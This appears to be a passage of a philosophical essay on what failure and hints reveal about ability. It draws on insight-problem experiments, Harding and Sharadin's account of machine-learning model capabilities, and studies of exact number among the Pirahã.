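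People can also solve a problem without having the thought in question. Someone who bends the tacks into a bracket and stands the candle on it has solved the problem without thinking of the box as a shelf, but this does not show that she was unable to think of it. People may also stop trying because they believe they have succeeded. Darwin wanted to explain heredity, and once he had pangenesis he had less reason to look for another explanation. And nobody can try to solve a problem they don't understand. If McGinn is right that there are questions humans cannot ask, we cannot find out whether humans could think of the answers by asking what they would think if they tried.

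The substitute therefore works best when the thinker understands the problem and can recognise an answer. Puzzle experiments usually meet these conditions, but a truth that answers no question anyone has thought of may not.

### What a language model can do

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply these ideas to AI. An ordinary language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, choosing each one based on the text so far. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random, with the same chance for each. It could therefore produce any text, including a correct proof or the solution to the candle problem. If it had 50,000 tokens to choose from, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer would be about one in 10⁴⁷. If "can" required only that success be possible, UNIFORM would be able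 to write anything, but Harding and Sharadin think that very few claims about its abilities are true.

A lucky answer from UNIFORM also would not show what a lucky idea shows about a person. When the fly landed on the box, the solver understood the idea that came to her and could have used it. If UNIFORM happened to print the same idea, its next output would almost certainly be gibberish. A single success shows that someone can think a thought only if we have reason to believe that she had the thought and did not merely produce the words.

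Harding and Sharadin therefore require a model to succeed reliably across a range of cases. They also separate its competence from its performance. They identify a language model with the mathematical function it computes, and count nearly everything else as background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the way the software cuts text into tokens, and the method of choosing a token from the model's probabilities. These conditions can greatly affect performance. Other researchers had found that models did significantly better on a set of abstract puzzles when the software cut the text into tokens differently, though the models presumably had the same underlying ability either way.

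Success can also be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen these vases before and memorised which were genuine, or he may be sorting them by condition in a batch where the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones. Likewise, if a user tells a model to answer "57" to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

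Their solution is a version of "she would succeed if she tried". They define a model as able to do a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. They call this "trying" for convenience and do not claim that the model wants or intends anything.

An evaluator can test whether an output was directed at the task by changing the input in two ways. The output should change when she changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24. It should stay the same if she changes something that does not matter, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead of "23 + 34". A model that is adding passes both tests. A model that is following the instruction to say "57" fails the first, because it still outputs "57" when the numbers change. UNIFORM fails the second, because its answers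 change when only the wording does. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail and checks how often the rest are correct.

This kind of trying avoids Meno's puzzle. The evaluator decides what the output was aimed at by seeing how it varies with the input, so the model does not need to have the answer in advance. But the method suits kinds of task, such as adding two-digit numbers, where there are thousands of pairs to test, better than particular thoughts, such as the thought that the box could be a shelf. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that for a very specific capability, every change to the input may matter, leaving no harmless changes to test. Their account can explain what it means for a model to be good at insight problems, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the model could have had one particular insight.

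The word "if" in the definition also creates a problem when a model never tries to do something. Suppose developers train a model never to try to produce hate speech, whatever anyone types. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest adopting a revision by Mandelkern and colleagues, under which a model is able to do something only if a suitable action is practically available to it. For a model that produces only text, they measure availability by the total probability of the texts that would count as doing it.

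This solves the problem of the perfectly trained model, but it makes availability a matter of degree. If the texts that would count have a total probability of one in a million, it is unclear whether the model cannot produce one or is just very unlikely to. Harding and Sharadin do not say how small the probability must be for the model to count as unable.

What a system cannot do may depend on what we hold fixed. Suppose a perfect filter blocks every harmful text a model writes before a user can see it. The model and filter together cannot give anyone such a text, but the model alone still can. A company asking what customers could do through its website should hold the filter fixed and vary the prompts. If it wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, it should not count on the filter.

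It is still harder to show that a model cannot do a task than to show that it can. If an evaluator finds one set of background conditions under which the model reliably succeeds, she has good evidence that it can do the task. To show that it cannot, she has to show that no such conditions exist, and she can try only a few of the possible prompts. A prompt that contains the answer should not count, since the model can succeed by copying it. Harding and Sharadin exclude this case because copying is not an attempt at the task. It is less clear whether a prompt that contains half the answer should count.

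## Does a hint reveal an ability or supply one?

A prompt that contains half the answer is a strong hint, but people also succeed after much weaker ones. Suppose a woman has been stuck on the candle problem for eight minutes. The experimenter says, "Have another look at the box," and she solves it at once. She may feel that she could have solved it all along and only needed a nudge, while the experimenter may feel that he gave her an idea she was missing, that the box mattered.

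Both could be partly right, since the hint may have contained some of the answer and she may have worked out the rest. The man at the party who forgot his neighbour's name is a simpler case. If his wife whispers that the name begins with M and he says "Miriam", most of the answer came from his memory, because a stranger with the same hint would have to choose among Mary, Margaret, Michelle and dozens of others. If she whispers "Miri", a stranger would do almost as well, so the man's success is little evidence that he knew the name.

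To judge a hint, then, we would like to know how much it would help someone who lacked the ability. This is easy with names but hard with the candle problem, because almost every adult understands the solution, and it isn't clear who would count as unable to think of it. Psychologists have instead varied the cues they give. A cue is anything added to a task that makes a thought more likely without stating it. Some cues contain almost none of the solution.

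### Full boxes and empty boxes

In Duncker's own version of the candle problem, people had to mount three candles on a door at eye level. *Thinking Outside of the Box* (Behrens, 2003) explains that Duncker put the candles, a few thumbtacks and three small pasteboard boxes on a table among many other objects. The boxes held the tacks, matches and candles for one group and were empty for the other. The people with full boxes had more trouble, and Duncker concluded that a fixed idea of what a thing is for may double the time people need.

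R. E. Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952 with larger groups. When the boxes were full, 12 of 29 people (41 per cent) solved the problem, compared with 24 of 28 (86 per cent) when they were empty. Popular accounts are unreliable on these numbers. For example, *What is Cognitive Fixedness?*, by the training company SIT, describes a version with a single candle and gives success rates of about 15 per cent for the full box and 80 per cent for the empty one.

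The people with empty boxes did not get a hint in the usual sense, since an empty box looks no more like a shelf than a full one does. But an empty box is an extra object with no obvious purpose, and someone might wonder why it is there. Adamson's figures therefore fit two explanations. The full boxes may have blocked an idea that people would otherwise have had, or the empty boxes may have suggested one they would otherwise have missed.

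In 1966, Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg found that people did better on the problem when the box had its own printed label. In a free association test afterwards, those who had failed were less likely to come up with the word "box". Glucksberg and Weisberg concluded that these people had not had the concept of a box available while they were working. If so, the label did supply the concept, but everyone already had it in memory.

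In *How do Presentation and Context Influence Representation for Functional Fixedness Tasks?* (2003), Frank and Ramscar doubted that the concept had been unavailable. They gave 68 Stanford students a written description of the problem, so every student read the word "box". Of those who read the plain text, 23 per cent found the solution, compared with 55 per cent when "candle", "book of matches" and "box of tacks" were underlined, and 47 per cent when each noun was underlined separately.

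The underlining contained no information about shelves, and it marked the other objects as well as the box. If the students were assigned their texts at random, the three groups should have been about equally able. So roughly a third of the students would have failed with the plain text but succeeded with the underlined one. It would be odd to say that these students lacked the ability to think of the solution and that the underlining supplied it.

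Each group had only about 23 students if the groups were equal in size, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the result. In a second study, Frank and Ramscar underlined either "box" alone or every relevant noun except "box", and report the same pattern. If underlining the other nouns helped too, the students did not need anyone to point out the box. Perhaps the underlining only made them read more slowly.

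### Problems that five-year-olds find easier

A child who has learned less about boxes may be better at finding a new use for one. In *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, German and Defeyter (2000) asked 60 children to help Bobo, a toy bear with short legs, get his toy lion down from a high shelf. The children could use some building bricks, a box and a few useless things such as a coin and a pencil. A tower of bricks alone was too short, so a child had to turn the box over and build the tower on top of it.

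Half of the children found the other objects inside the box, and the other half found them beside it. Each condition had only about ten children of each age.

| Age | Used the box (objects inside it) | Used the box (objects beside it) | Average time (inside) | Average time (beside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 45 seconds | 56 seconds |
| 6 | 60% | 90% | 114 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 7 | 40% | 89% | 115 seconds | 29 seconds |

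The times are for the children who used the box. The oldest children were the fastest when the objects were beside the box, but took more than twice as long as the five-year-olds when the objects were inside it.

Because the groups were so small, the same psychologists repeated the experiment with 100 more children aged five and seven. Among the five-year-olds, 64 per cent used the box when it was full and 65 per cent when it was not. Among the seven-year-olds, the figures were 18 per cent and 89 per cent.

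This helps to decide between the two descriptions of Adamson's result. If a separate, empty box were a hint, it should have helped the five-year-olds, since about a third of them failed, but it made no difference to them. The simpler explanation is that the full box was an obstacle for the seven-year-olds and emptying it removed the obstacle, though it is possible that five-year-olds are just bad at taking hints.

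The seven-year-olds did so well with the separate box that they must have had every concept they needed. They probably failed with the full box because of something they had that the younger children lacked. A psychologist who had tested only with full boxes might have concluded that, between the ages of five and seven, children lose the ability to think of a box as a step.

The five-year-olds may not have known that boxes are for holding things, so *Acquiring an understanding of design* (Defeyter and German, 2003) compared children who knew equally well what the tools were for. In one experiment, 120 children had to use a long pencil to push a soft toy out of the middle of a transparent tube, and some of them first saw the pencil used for writing. In a second experiment, the tools were new to all the children, so nobody could have formed a habit of using them in a certain way. All the children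 did well if they had seen no demonstration, but among those who had seen one, the five-year-olds were much faster than the older children.

Defeyter and German explain this by a change in how children think about tools. When told about an object that was made to trap bugs but is now used to collect raindrops, most adults say it is really for trapping bugs. Five-year-olds choose the two answers equally often. They seem to think a tool is for whatever its user wants, whereas by seven most children think it is for what its maker intended. If this is right, a single demonstration is enough to fix a tool's purpose for an older child. The older children's idea of a tool is usually an advantage and gets in the way only when a problem calls for an unusual use.

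This idea of a tool might come from growing up among things with only one use, such as olive pitters and staple guns. *Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture* (German and Barrett, 2005) tested 29 people aged 12 to 25 from two Shuar villages in the Ecuadorian Amazon, where people have fewer manufactured objects and put many of them to several uses. One problem was much like Bobo's. The other required using a spoon as a bridge, and the spoon was either in a cup of rice or beside it. Those who saw the spoon in the rice were slower to pick it up and to finish. The results for the box were weaker. People who found it full seemed to take longer to choose it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they did not take reliably longer to solve the problem. So fixation occurs where specialised tools are rare, but 29 people are too few to tell whether it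 is as strong there as elsewhere.

### Hints that people did not notice

Maier (1931), in *Reasoning in Humans*, found that when people solve a problem after a hint, their reports of whether the hint helped can be badly wrong.

Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a large room and asked 61 students at the University of Chicago, one at a time, to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. The room contained poles, clamps, pliers, chairs and extension cords, and most people quickly found an ordinary solution, such as pulling the second cord in with a pole. Maier then asked for a different one. He wanted them to tie a weight to the cord in the middle of the room, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other cord.

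Twenty-four students thought of this without help. When another student had worked for at least ten minutes and run out of ideas, Maier walked to the window and brushed against the middle cord on the way, making it sway. If the student still had not found the solution within a few minutes, he handed over a pair of pliers and said that there was another solution using only these. If that failed too, he brushed against the cord again.

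Of the remaining 37 students, 19 solved the problem after the cord swayed. One more solved it after receiving the pliers, and three did when the cord swayed again. The other 14 never did. The 23 who succeeded did so an average of 42 seconds after the hint that worked. Yet only seven of them mentioned the swaying cord when Maier asked where the idea had come from. Most of the others said he might have touched the cord but they had paid no attention, and four insisted they had not seen it move.

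These students might have found the answer without the hint, given a little more time. To check, Maier gave 55 other people no hints and as long as they liked, and asked them to try for at least half an hour. Of those who found the pendulum, 80 per cent did so in the first ten minutes. If that pattern had held in the main experiment, where 24 students succeeded without help, about six more would have succeeded with extra time alone. But 23 succeeded after hints, so the cord probably helped most of them, including many who were sure that it had not.

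People can also credit the wrong hint. In a small follow-up, Maier twirled a weight on a string in front of people and, some minutes later, made the cord sway. Three of them solved the problem only after the cord swayed, and all three said the twirling had helped them. Someone who says "I would have got there on my own" may be sincere, but her report is poor evidence of whether a hint revealed her ability or supplied part of the answer.

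When Maier showed the solution to the 14 students who had failed, they saw at once what the hints had been for and could not understand why they had missed them. They could grasp the solution, but they had not come up with it even after two good hints.

### When a good idea hides a better one

People can also miss a thought because they already have a solution that works, unlike the candle solver, who has none. In 2008 the psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong chess players a position with a famous five-move checkmate and a less familiar three-move one, and asked for the shortest. Players found the familiar mate and then said they were looking for a quicker one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar mate.

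When the experimenters moved a bishop so that the familiar mate no longer worked, players of similar strength could find the shorter one. The change didn't tell them where to look. It only removed the idea that had been holding their attention, so players of that strength already had the ability to find the shorter mate. Only players who knew the familiar mate could get stuck on it.

Gabrielle Adams and colleagues found in 2021 that people often don't think of taking something away. In one of their experiments, people had to strengthen a Lego structure so that its roof would hold a brick. The roof rested on a single block at one corner. People could earn a dollar for a stable roof, but each piece they added cost them ten cents. The cheapest solution was to remove the block and let the roof sit flat on the layer below. With the ordinary instructions, 41 per cent of people did this. When the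 experimenters also mentioned that removing pieces was free, 61 per cent did.

People already know that a Lego brick comes off. Still, this cue gave away much more of the answer than a line under the word "box", because it mentioned removing pieces and the solution was to remove a piece. People only had to work out which one. The rise of 20 percentage points is good evidence that many people overlook subtraction, but weaker evidence of what they would eventually have thought of on their own.

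### Why the idea does not come

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for these failures, and they lead us to expect different hints to work.

Perhaps the solver, in Mark Keane's words (quoted by German and Defeyter), "fails to get access to the right plans in long-term memory". Steven Smith proposed that failed attempts make this worse, because repeating the same wrong ideas strengthens them. If so, almost any mention of the missing idea should help, and so should a break, because the wrong ideas would have time to fade. The students in Maier's experiment who had most trouble did keep returning to anchoring one of the cords, and Glucksberg and Weisberg's labels also fit this explanation. The Stanford result fits less well, because the students who failed there had the word "box" in front of them the whole time.

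Stellan Ohlsson argued in 1984 that a stuck solver has described the problem in the wrong way. Suppose she needs a weight for Maier's pendulum and there is a hammer on the table. She has to think of it as a tool instead of a hammer, and then simply as something people make. That may lead her to think of clocks, and then of pendulums. On this view, a hint should help only if it changes how she describes the problem.

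Maier's results fit this well. People who were given the pliers immediately thought of using them as tongs and wished they were longer, so they still thought of the pliers under the old description, and the hint didn't help. The swaying cord helped more because, as Maier points out, it is already nearly a pendulum. The underlining is harder to explain this way. The phrase "box of tacks" describes the box as a container, so underlining it should have helped little, but it worked at least as well as underlining "box" and "tacks" separately. Frank and Ramscar conclude that people can have a partial or a more complete idea of an object in mind, and that a small change in attention can move them from one to the other. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why underlining the whole phrase worked so well.

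Adams's Lego builders and the chess players may have failed for another reason. A person may stop searching once she has a good enough solution, or keep searching in the wrong place. Someone who has stopped may need only encouragement or a reason to continue. Someone in the chess players' position needs more than that, because the players already had a reason to continue and thought they were doing so. Removing the familiar idea helped them.

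Whether a hint reveals an ability or supplies one depends on why the solver was stuck. If the idea was already in her memory, or she would have reached it by searching a little longer, the hint reveals an ability she already had. If she had to redescribe the problem, the hint may supply part of the new description. Maier's cord is a borderline case because it set people thinking about movement, but they still had to think of adding a weight. Seven of the 23 students reached the solution in these two steps. Some of them first threw things at the cord, or said they wished the wind would blow harder.

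A person may also have more than one of these difficulties. In Katona's five-square problem, people must move three matchsticks to turn five squares into four. According to *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem*, people who have come to see the puzzle in the right way may still fail to solve it because there are so many possible moves. The same may be true of the nine-dot puzzle, in which people must join nine dots with four straight lines. So a good hint may fail because it removes one obstacle but leaves another.

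### Ranking hints by how much they contain

Instead of asking whether a hint reveals an ability or supplies one, we can ask how small a hint is enough. An experimenter could give the candle solver a series of cues, moving on to the next only when she is stuck:

1. "Please keep trying."
2. "Any of the things on the table might be useful."
3. "The box is useful."
4. "You can use the box for something other than holding tacks."
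5. "The box can hold the candle up."

The weakest cue that works shows how much help she needed. If she succeeds after the first cue, she could generate the idea herself and had only given up too soon. If she succeeds after the third, she needed help to find the right object but worked out what to do with it. After the fifth, she only has to fix the box to the wall. Doing so shows that she grasps the idea but hardly shows that she could have come up with it. If she is still stuck, the experimenter can tell her the solution and see whether she understands it.

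This also lets us apply the account of obstacles in Lewis's late notes, because the weakest cue that works measures how different things had to be before she could succeed.

The experimenter has to give the weakest cue first, because nobody can forget a strong hint and try again with a weaker one. Some people will succeed after a cue only because they have had more time, so a comparison group should get the same time and no cues, like Maier's 55. Someone who fails after the second cue may still be able to think of the solution on another day, so the test can show that a certain amount of help was enough, but not that she would always need that much.

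The cues in a single series have a clear order, because the solver remembers the earlier ones and each new cue adds to them. But the steps may be very unequal. If one person solves the problem after the second cue and another after the fourth, we know who needed more help, but not how much more. To compare cues for different problems, or to decide whether Maier's pliers contained more of the answer than his swaying cord, we need a measure of information.

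For the neighbour's name, we can measure in bits how much information a hint provides. A cue that reduces N equally likely answers to k provides log₂(N/k) bits. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common women's names, of which 60 begin with M and two begin with "Miri". Picking one name from the thousand takes about ten bits. The letter M provides about four, so the man had to supply the other six from memory. "Miri" provides about nine, so he had to supply only about one.

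There is no such list for the candle problem, because nobody knows how many ideas a person might have about a candle and a box, or how likely each one is. We can calculate bits from success rates instead, counting one bit for each doubling of the chance of success, but this measures how much a cue helps a particular group of people, not how much of the solution it contains. The underlining at Stanford, which raised success from 23 to 55 per cent, would count as about 1.3 bits, although it has nothing to do with shelves. Taking the objects out of Bobo's box would count as about 2.3 bits for a seven-year-old and almost none for a five-year-old.

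The test depends on distinguishing a cue's content from its effect. When a cue that contains very little has a large effect, we infer that the solver supplied the rest. If we define a cue's content by its effect, the effect can never exceed the content, and we can credit nothing to the solver.

A cue can also contain nearly the whole solution and still help few people. In another of Duncker's problems, a patient has a tumour in his abdomen. Surgery, or any ray strong enough to destroy the tumour, would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions so that they meet there. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave some people a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers over several weak bridges at once. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, 10 per cent of people solved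 the problem unaided and 30 per cent did after reading one such story. Success rose to 75 per cent among people who read more than one story or were told to use the fortress story.

The story contains the solution for anyone who sees how it resembles the problem. Many people still needed to be told to use it, although that instruction contains nothing about rays or tumours and would be useless to someone who had not read a story. So we cannot always assign each cue a fixed amount of information, because how much a cue provides may depend on which other cues the solver has.

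An experimenter could use other people's judgements to estimate how much information a cue contains. She might list 16 proposals for fixing the candle to the wall, including the correct one, and show them with a single cue to people who have never seen the problem. If the cue is a set of underlined nouns, they can only guess, and will choose the correct proposal about one time in 16. If the cue is "the box can hold the candle up", they will nearly always choose correctly, so the cue contains close to four bits. This measures a cue's content separately from its effect on the person trying to solve the problem. But the result depends on the list. If half the proposals use the box as a shelf in slightly different ways, the same cue will leave eight possibilities and contain only one bit.

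## Does failure by everyone show inability?

In every candle experiment, some people solved the problem without help, so the solution was not beyond people in general. Failure was closer to universal in two other tests. One is the nine-dot puzzle, which some researchers have described as unsolvable for ordinary minds. The other is a set of number tasks that researchers gave to the Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon whose language seems to have no number words.

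### Nine dots and four lines

The nine dots form a square, with three rows of three. The task is to join them all with four straight lines, without lifting the pen or going back over a line. People usually change direction only on dots, which makes the task impossible because they would need five lines. In the solution, the first line runs from left to right along the top row and continues to where a fourth dot would be. The second runs diagonally down through two more dots and stops below the left-hand column. The third goes up that column to the starting point, and the fourth runs through the centre to the bottom right corner.

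Typically, fewer than 5 per cent of people solve the nine-dot problem within ten minutes. The traditional explanation is that the dots look like a square and people are reluctant to draw outside it. If that were the whole difficulty, people should succeed once they are told to leave the square. Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba gave people that instruction in 1981. *Training for Insight* (Kershaw and Ohlsson, 2001) reports that it worked only when combined with hints that gave away part of the solution.

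Even strong hints can fail. In *When insight just won't come*, Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor (2001) gave people the nine-dot problem on paper shaded to show the shape of the solution, which made almost no difference. Performance improved only slightly when they also told people to go outside the square. In another experiment, people practised drawing the correct shape on closely related puzzles, but almost none of them could then solve the nine-dot problem. The shading helped far fewer people than an empty tack box does in the candle problem, even though it showed far more of the answer.

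Kershaw and Ohlsson suspected that the nine-dot problem contains several difficulties at once. The solver has to turn twice in empty space, let her lines cross, and pick up dots inside the figure. Turning in empty space seems to be especially hard. When MacGregor and colleagues gave people four attempts at each of two variants, 88 per cent solved the one in which every turn falls on a dot, but only 27 per cent solved the one with a single turn off the dots.

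In 2004, Kershaw and Ohlsson sorted the causes of difficulty in the nine-dot problem into perception, knowledge and processing. The dots look like a closed figure, people have learned from children's puzzles to change direction at dots, and there are many possible lines to consider. In *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*, Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne found that training people to overcome such difficulties had a small but significant effect.

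Several moderate difficulties can together make almost everyone fail. Suppose a task has three difficulties, a third of people would get past each one, and getting past one doesn't change the chance of getting past the others. Then one person in 27, or about 4 per cent, gets past all three. A hint that removes one difficulty raises success to one in nine. Most people still fail, so an experimenter with a small group may conclude that the hint was useless.

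### The claim that nobody could solve it

In 2012, Richard Chi and Allan Snyder of the University of Sydney reported that a weak electric current could help people solve the puzzle. They passed the current through participants' scalps for ten minutes to reduce activity in the left anterior temporal lobe, near the temple, and increase it in the right. Nobody solved the puzzle before the stimulation or with a sham version, but 14 of the 33 people who received the real current solved it.

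A current contains no information about dots, so this would be striking evidence of a hidden ability. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, a 2019 review, repeated the result as established. But in 2012 the psychologist Chris Chambers had called the experiment flawed and the university's publicity nonsense on his blog, NeuroChambers.

A different method gave some apparent support. Yan, Scheinost and colleagues showed people their own brain activity in a scanner and had them try to increase it in the right temporal lobe. Of those who increased it, 44 per cent solved the puzzle. However, people who can do this may also differ from others in other ways, so the increase itself may not have helped them. The paper also lists an "Alan Snyder" as an author, presumably the same Snyder, so this may not be independent support.

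An attempt to reproduce the original result failed. Aycicegi-Dinn, Göral and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) and the 9-dot problem*, found that one of 24 people solved the puzzle with the current and one of 26 with the sham. In a second study, which followed the 2012 procedure more closely, two of 13 people in each group solved it. Across both studies, three of 37 people succeeded with the current and three of 39 without it. If the current had worked as well as Chi and Snyder reported, about 16 of the 37 should have succeeded.

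The three people in the sham groups matter more for the question of inability, because they solved a supposedly unsolvable puzzle without any current. Researchers could have missed such people by chance. If 5 per cent of people can solve a puzzle, a random group of 30 has about one chance in five of containing nobody who can.

Even a reliable success rate of 5 per cent is ambiguous. Perhaps one person in 20 can solve the puzzle and the others cannot, or perhaps everyone has a one-in-20 chance on any given attempt. Testing many people once each cannot distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter would have to give the people who failed several more attempts and see whether any of them succeeded.

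The nine-dot problem lies somewhere between "did not" and "could not". Everyone who tries it can draw a line past a dot, and people readily understand the solution when they see it. The puzzle's inventor must also have known the solution, though he may have drawn the four lines first and put the dots on them afterwards. But "did not" makes the failure sound like an oversight, and people who have overlooked something usually need only a small hint. Most people who try the puzzle face something closer to what Lewis, in his late notes, called an obstacle, because small changes do not remove it.

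More time may not help either. As long as the solver assumes that lines must turn on dots, none of the drawings she tries will be a solution. If she drops the assumption, she can turn anywhere on the page, which leaves her too many drawings to search.

### Exact numbers without number words

People who fail the nine-dot problem have all the concepts they need to solve it. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), however, the psychologist Peter Gordon argued that the Pirahã lacked concepts they needed for the number tasks they failed. He wanted to know whether a language could prevent its speakers from entertaining a concept, an idea associated with the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf.

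Gordon thought the Pirahã had words for one, two and many, though he noticed that they used "one" loosely. Seven people took part in his experiments, and four men provided most of the data. In the simplest task, he laid out a row of batteries and asked for a row with the same number. People did well with two or three batteries, and with larger numbers they were right about 75 per cent of the time. They did much worse when the row pointed away from them, or when they saw it for only a second.

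Gordon found that for numbers above three, the spread of their answers (the standard deviation) stayed at about 0.15 times the number of objects. With eight objects, answers were typically off by about one. College students show the same pattern when they estimate a number without counting. Gordon concluded that people without number words cannot represent exact quantities even as small as four or five, and called this "a rare and perhaps unique case for strong linguistic determinism".

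One of his own results fits badly with this. When he spaced the batteries unevenly, people matched rows of seven to ten almost perfectly. He suggests that they treated each row as several groups of two or three and matched one group at a time. That would explain how they did it without a concept of seven, but the result still shows that they could match a large number exactly when the arrangement helped them.

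In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) repeated several of Gordon's tasks with 14 Pirahã adults. They used spools of thread and balloons, which the Pirahã already knew and could handle easily, and laid them out on a flat table. Gordon had used an uneven surface, and Frank and colleagues suspect that his batteries rolled about and caused some of the mistakes in his simplest task. They also demonstrated most of the tasks and corrected mistakes on practice trials with two or three objects, so that people would know they had to match the number exactly.

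In *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* (2013), the linguist Caleb Everett describes a further test that he and Keren Madora ran with 14 people from a different village. They used the same materials and procedures for three of the tasks.

| Task | Correct, Frank and colleagues | Correct, Everett and Madora |
|---|---|---|
| Match a row of spools in front of you | 54 of 56 | 32 of 56 |
| Match a row with uneven gaps | 50 of 56 | not reported |
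| Match a row that points away from you | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Match a row after it has been hidden | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Match spools dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 | not reported |

The studies agree on the harder tasks but disagree on the simplest one. The disagreement matters because the simplest task doesn't require remembering the number of spools. A person can put one balloon beside each spool and stop when there are no spools left, just as a teacher can see that every child has a chair without counting either. She doesn't need any idea of seven to do this, but she does need to understand that one extra balloon means the two sets no longer match. Gordon's conclusion seems to rule out that understanding.

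Everett thinks the successful group had help. Madora had lived in their village and taught people to count with number words she had invented. Frank and colleagues had not known about these lessons. Madora reported that people did better on the tasks if they learned the words. In reply, Frank (2012) points out in *Cross-cultural differences in representations and routines for exact number* that people in that village showed no sign of knowing such words when his team asked them how many spools there were. He allows that the lessons may still have helped them work out a way of matching.

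Other psychologists were sceptical for different reasons. According to Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon*, Stanislas Dehaene did not believe the 2008 result, and Elizabeth Spelke raised the possibility of experimental bias.

If Everett is right, untrained Pirahã adults often fail to match a row exactly, but they can learn to do it when someone teaches them to count. They may have lacked the idea of an exact match before the teaching, but they were able to learn it. If Frank is right, they can match a row exactly without being taught. Because the studies agree only on the harder tasks, they are better evidence that untrained people have trouble remembering a number than that they lack the idea of an exact match.

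Everett also tried tasks with familiar movements. He stomped with his foot and a log, as the Pirahã do when they dance, and asked ten people to stomp the same number of times. Everyone copied one stomp correctly, but people averaged 3.75 stomps after he gave two, and 6.5 after he gave five. Everett takes this as further evidence that they struggle with exact quantities. The result for two suggests another explanation, because Pirahã speakers usually match two objects without difficulty. Perhaps they thought he wanted more of the same stomping, rather than the same number of stomps. He had only one day for these tests, and he admits that the answers in a similar task with a paddle could suggest that people had misunderstood it.

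### People who have the concept and still fail

A good way to find out what a failure shows is to give the same task to people who certainly have the concept. Frank and his collaborators gave the matching tasks to English speakers who had to repeat a recorded text aloud as they heard it, which made it hard to count under their breath. The speakers made few mistakes when matching a row in front of them, but in the hardest tasks they estimated, much as the Pirahã did. Their failure did not mean that they lacked the concept of exact numbers. For a few minutes they had lost the use of number words, which they apparently relied on to keep a number in mind.

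The comparison is imperfect. When the row pointed away from them, the English speakers made different kinds of errors from the Pirahã, perhaps because they were matching small groups of objects and losing track. The English speakers also had a lifetime of practice with numbers. Still, the experiment shows that failing the harder tasks does not prove that people lack the concept of an exact number, since people who have the concept can also fail when they cannot use number words.

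Frank also describes deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned to count in sign language, though they lived among people who used money every day. They too could match a row in front of them and did worse when they had to remember a number. But they were visibly unsure about larger quantities. They knew there was a right answer and that they had no way of finding it, so they were aware of what they were missing, unlike the man who had never thought of the driveway regulation.

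People can also keep track of quantities without number words. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports a study in which Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages without words for high exact numbers, did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne. They often remembered how objects were arranged, while the Melbourne children relied on words. The paper also reports contrary evidence from the Tsimane' of Bolivia, among whom how well a person matched exact numbers depended on how high that person could count. Because the Tsimane' share a language and a culture, a general difference between peoples is a harder way to explain this link.

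The philosophers Laurence and Margolis go further in *Linguistic Determinism and the Innate Basis of Number*, arguing that people are born with some precise representations of number. The matching tasks do not establish that, because a person can match two rows without representing how many objects are in either. The evidence instead supports a view close to the one John Locke held in 1690. Butterworth (2004) explains in *What happens when you can't count past four?* that Locke had heard that a people in Brazil could not count to a thousand. Locke thought that names for numbers help us calculate and keep numbers distinct, but that we can have ideas of number without them.

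### Notation and training

Written numerals help even more than spoken ones. Suppose someone wants to know what 37 times 24 is. Without any notation, she could lay out 24 rows of 37 pebbles and count them all, and she would probably lose her place. In ordinary notation, the 2 in 24 means two tens because of where it stands, so she can split the problem into small parts:

1. 4 × 7 = 28. Write 8 and carry 2.
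2. 4 × 3 = 12, and the carried 2 makes 14. So 4 × 37 = 148.
3. 2 × 37 = 74. Move this one place to the left to get 740.
4. 148 + 740 = 888.

Someone multiplying 37 by 24 on paper only needs to know the products of single digits and how to add. She can write down the intermediate results, and she never has to imagine 888 things. In Roman numerals the same problem is XXXVII times XXIV, and the letters are very little help in reaching the answer, DCCCLXXXVIII.

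Place value also makes some new thoughts easy. A child who understands it can see that there is no largest number, because she can write another digit after any number.

But people also need a method for using their numerals. The Oksapmin of Papua New Guinea traditionally counted on 27 parts of the body, starting at one hand, going up the arm, over the head and down to the other hand. In research by Geoffrey Saxe that Frank describes, people with little experience of money had trouble adding 8 and 6. They could count to the eighth body part and keep going, but had no way to tell when they had counted six more. People who handled money more often had found ways to keep track. The most successful was to split the body in two and count the 6 on the second arm, starting from the other hand. These people had the same bodies and number system as those who failed, but a better method for using them.

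Anyone who claims that people cannot think something should therefore specify whether they mean without aids, with aids, or after learning. The Pirahã adults in these studies could not reliably remember the exact size of a row without aids, but they probably could with a simple one. A person who can put one balloon beside each spool could do so before the experimenter hides the spools, and the balloons would then preserve the exact number, even if she had no word for it. None of these experiments tested this.

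It is less certain what the Pirahã could do if they learned number words. Everett says they would "undoubtedly excel" at such tasks if they met number words in childhood. He also notes that many attempts to teach them mathematics have failed, which he says fits their difficulty with exact quantities. Adults have been reluctant to adopt number words, and he reports that they have little interest in most tools that outsiders offer. His prediction about children is plausible, because children everywhere seem to learn the number words that adults around them use, but he had not tested it by teaching Pirahã children from an early age.

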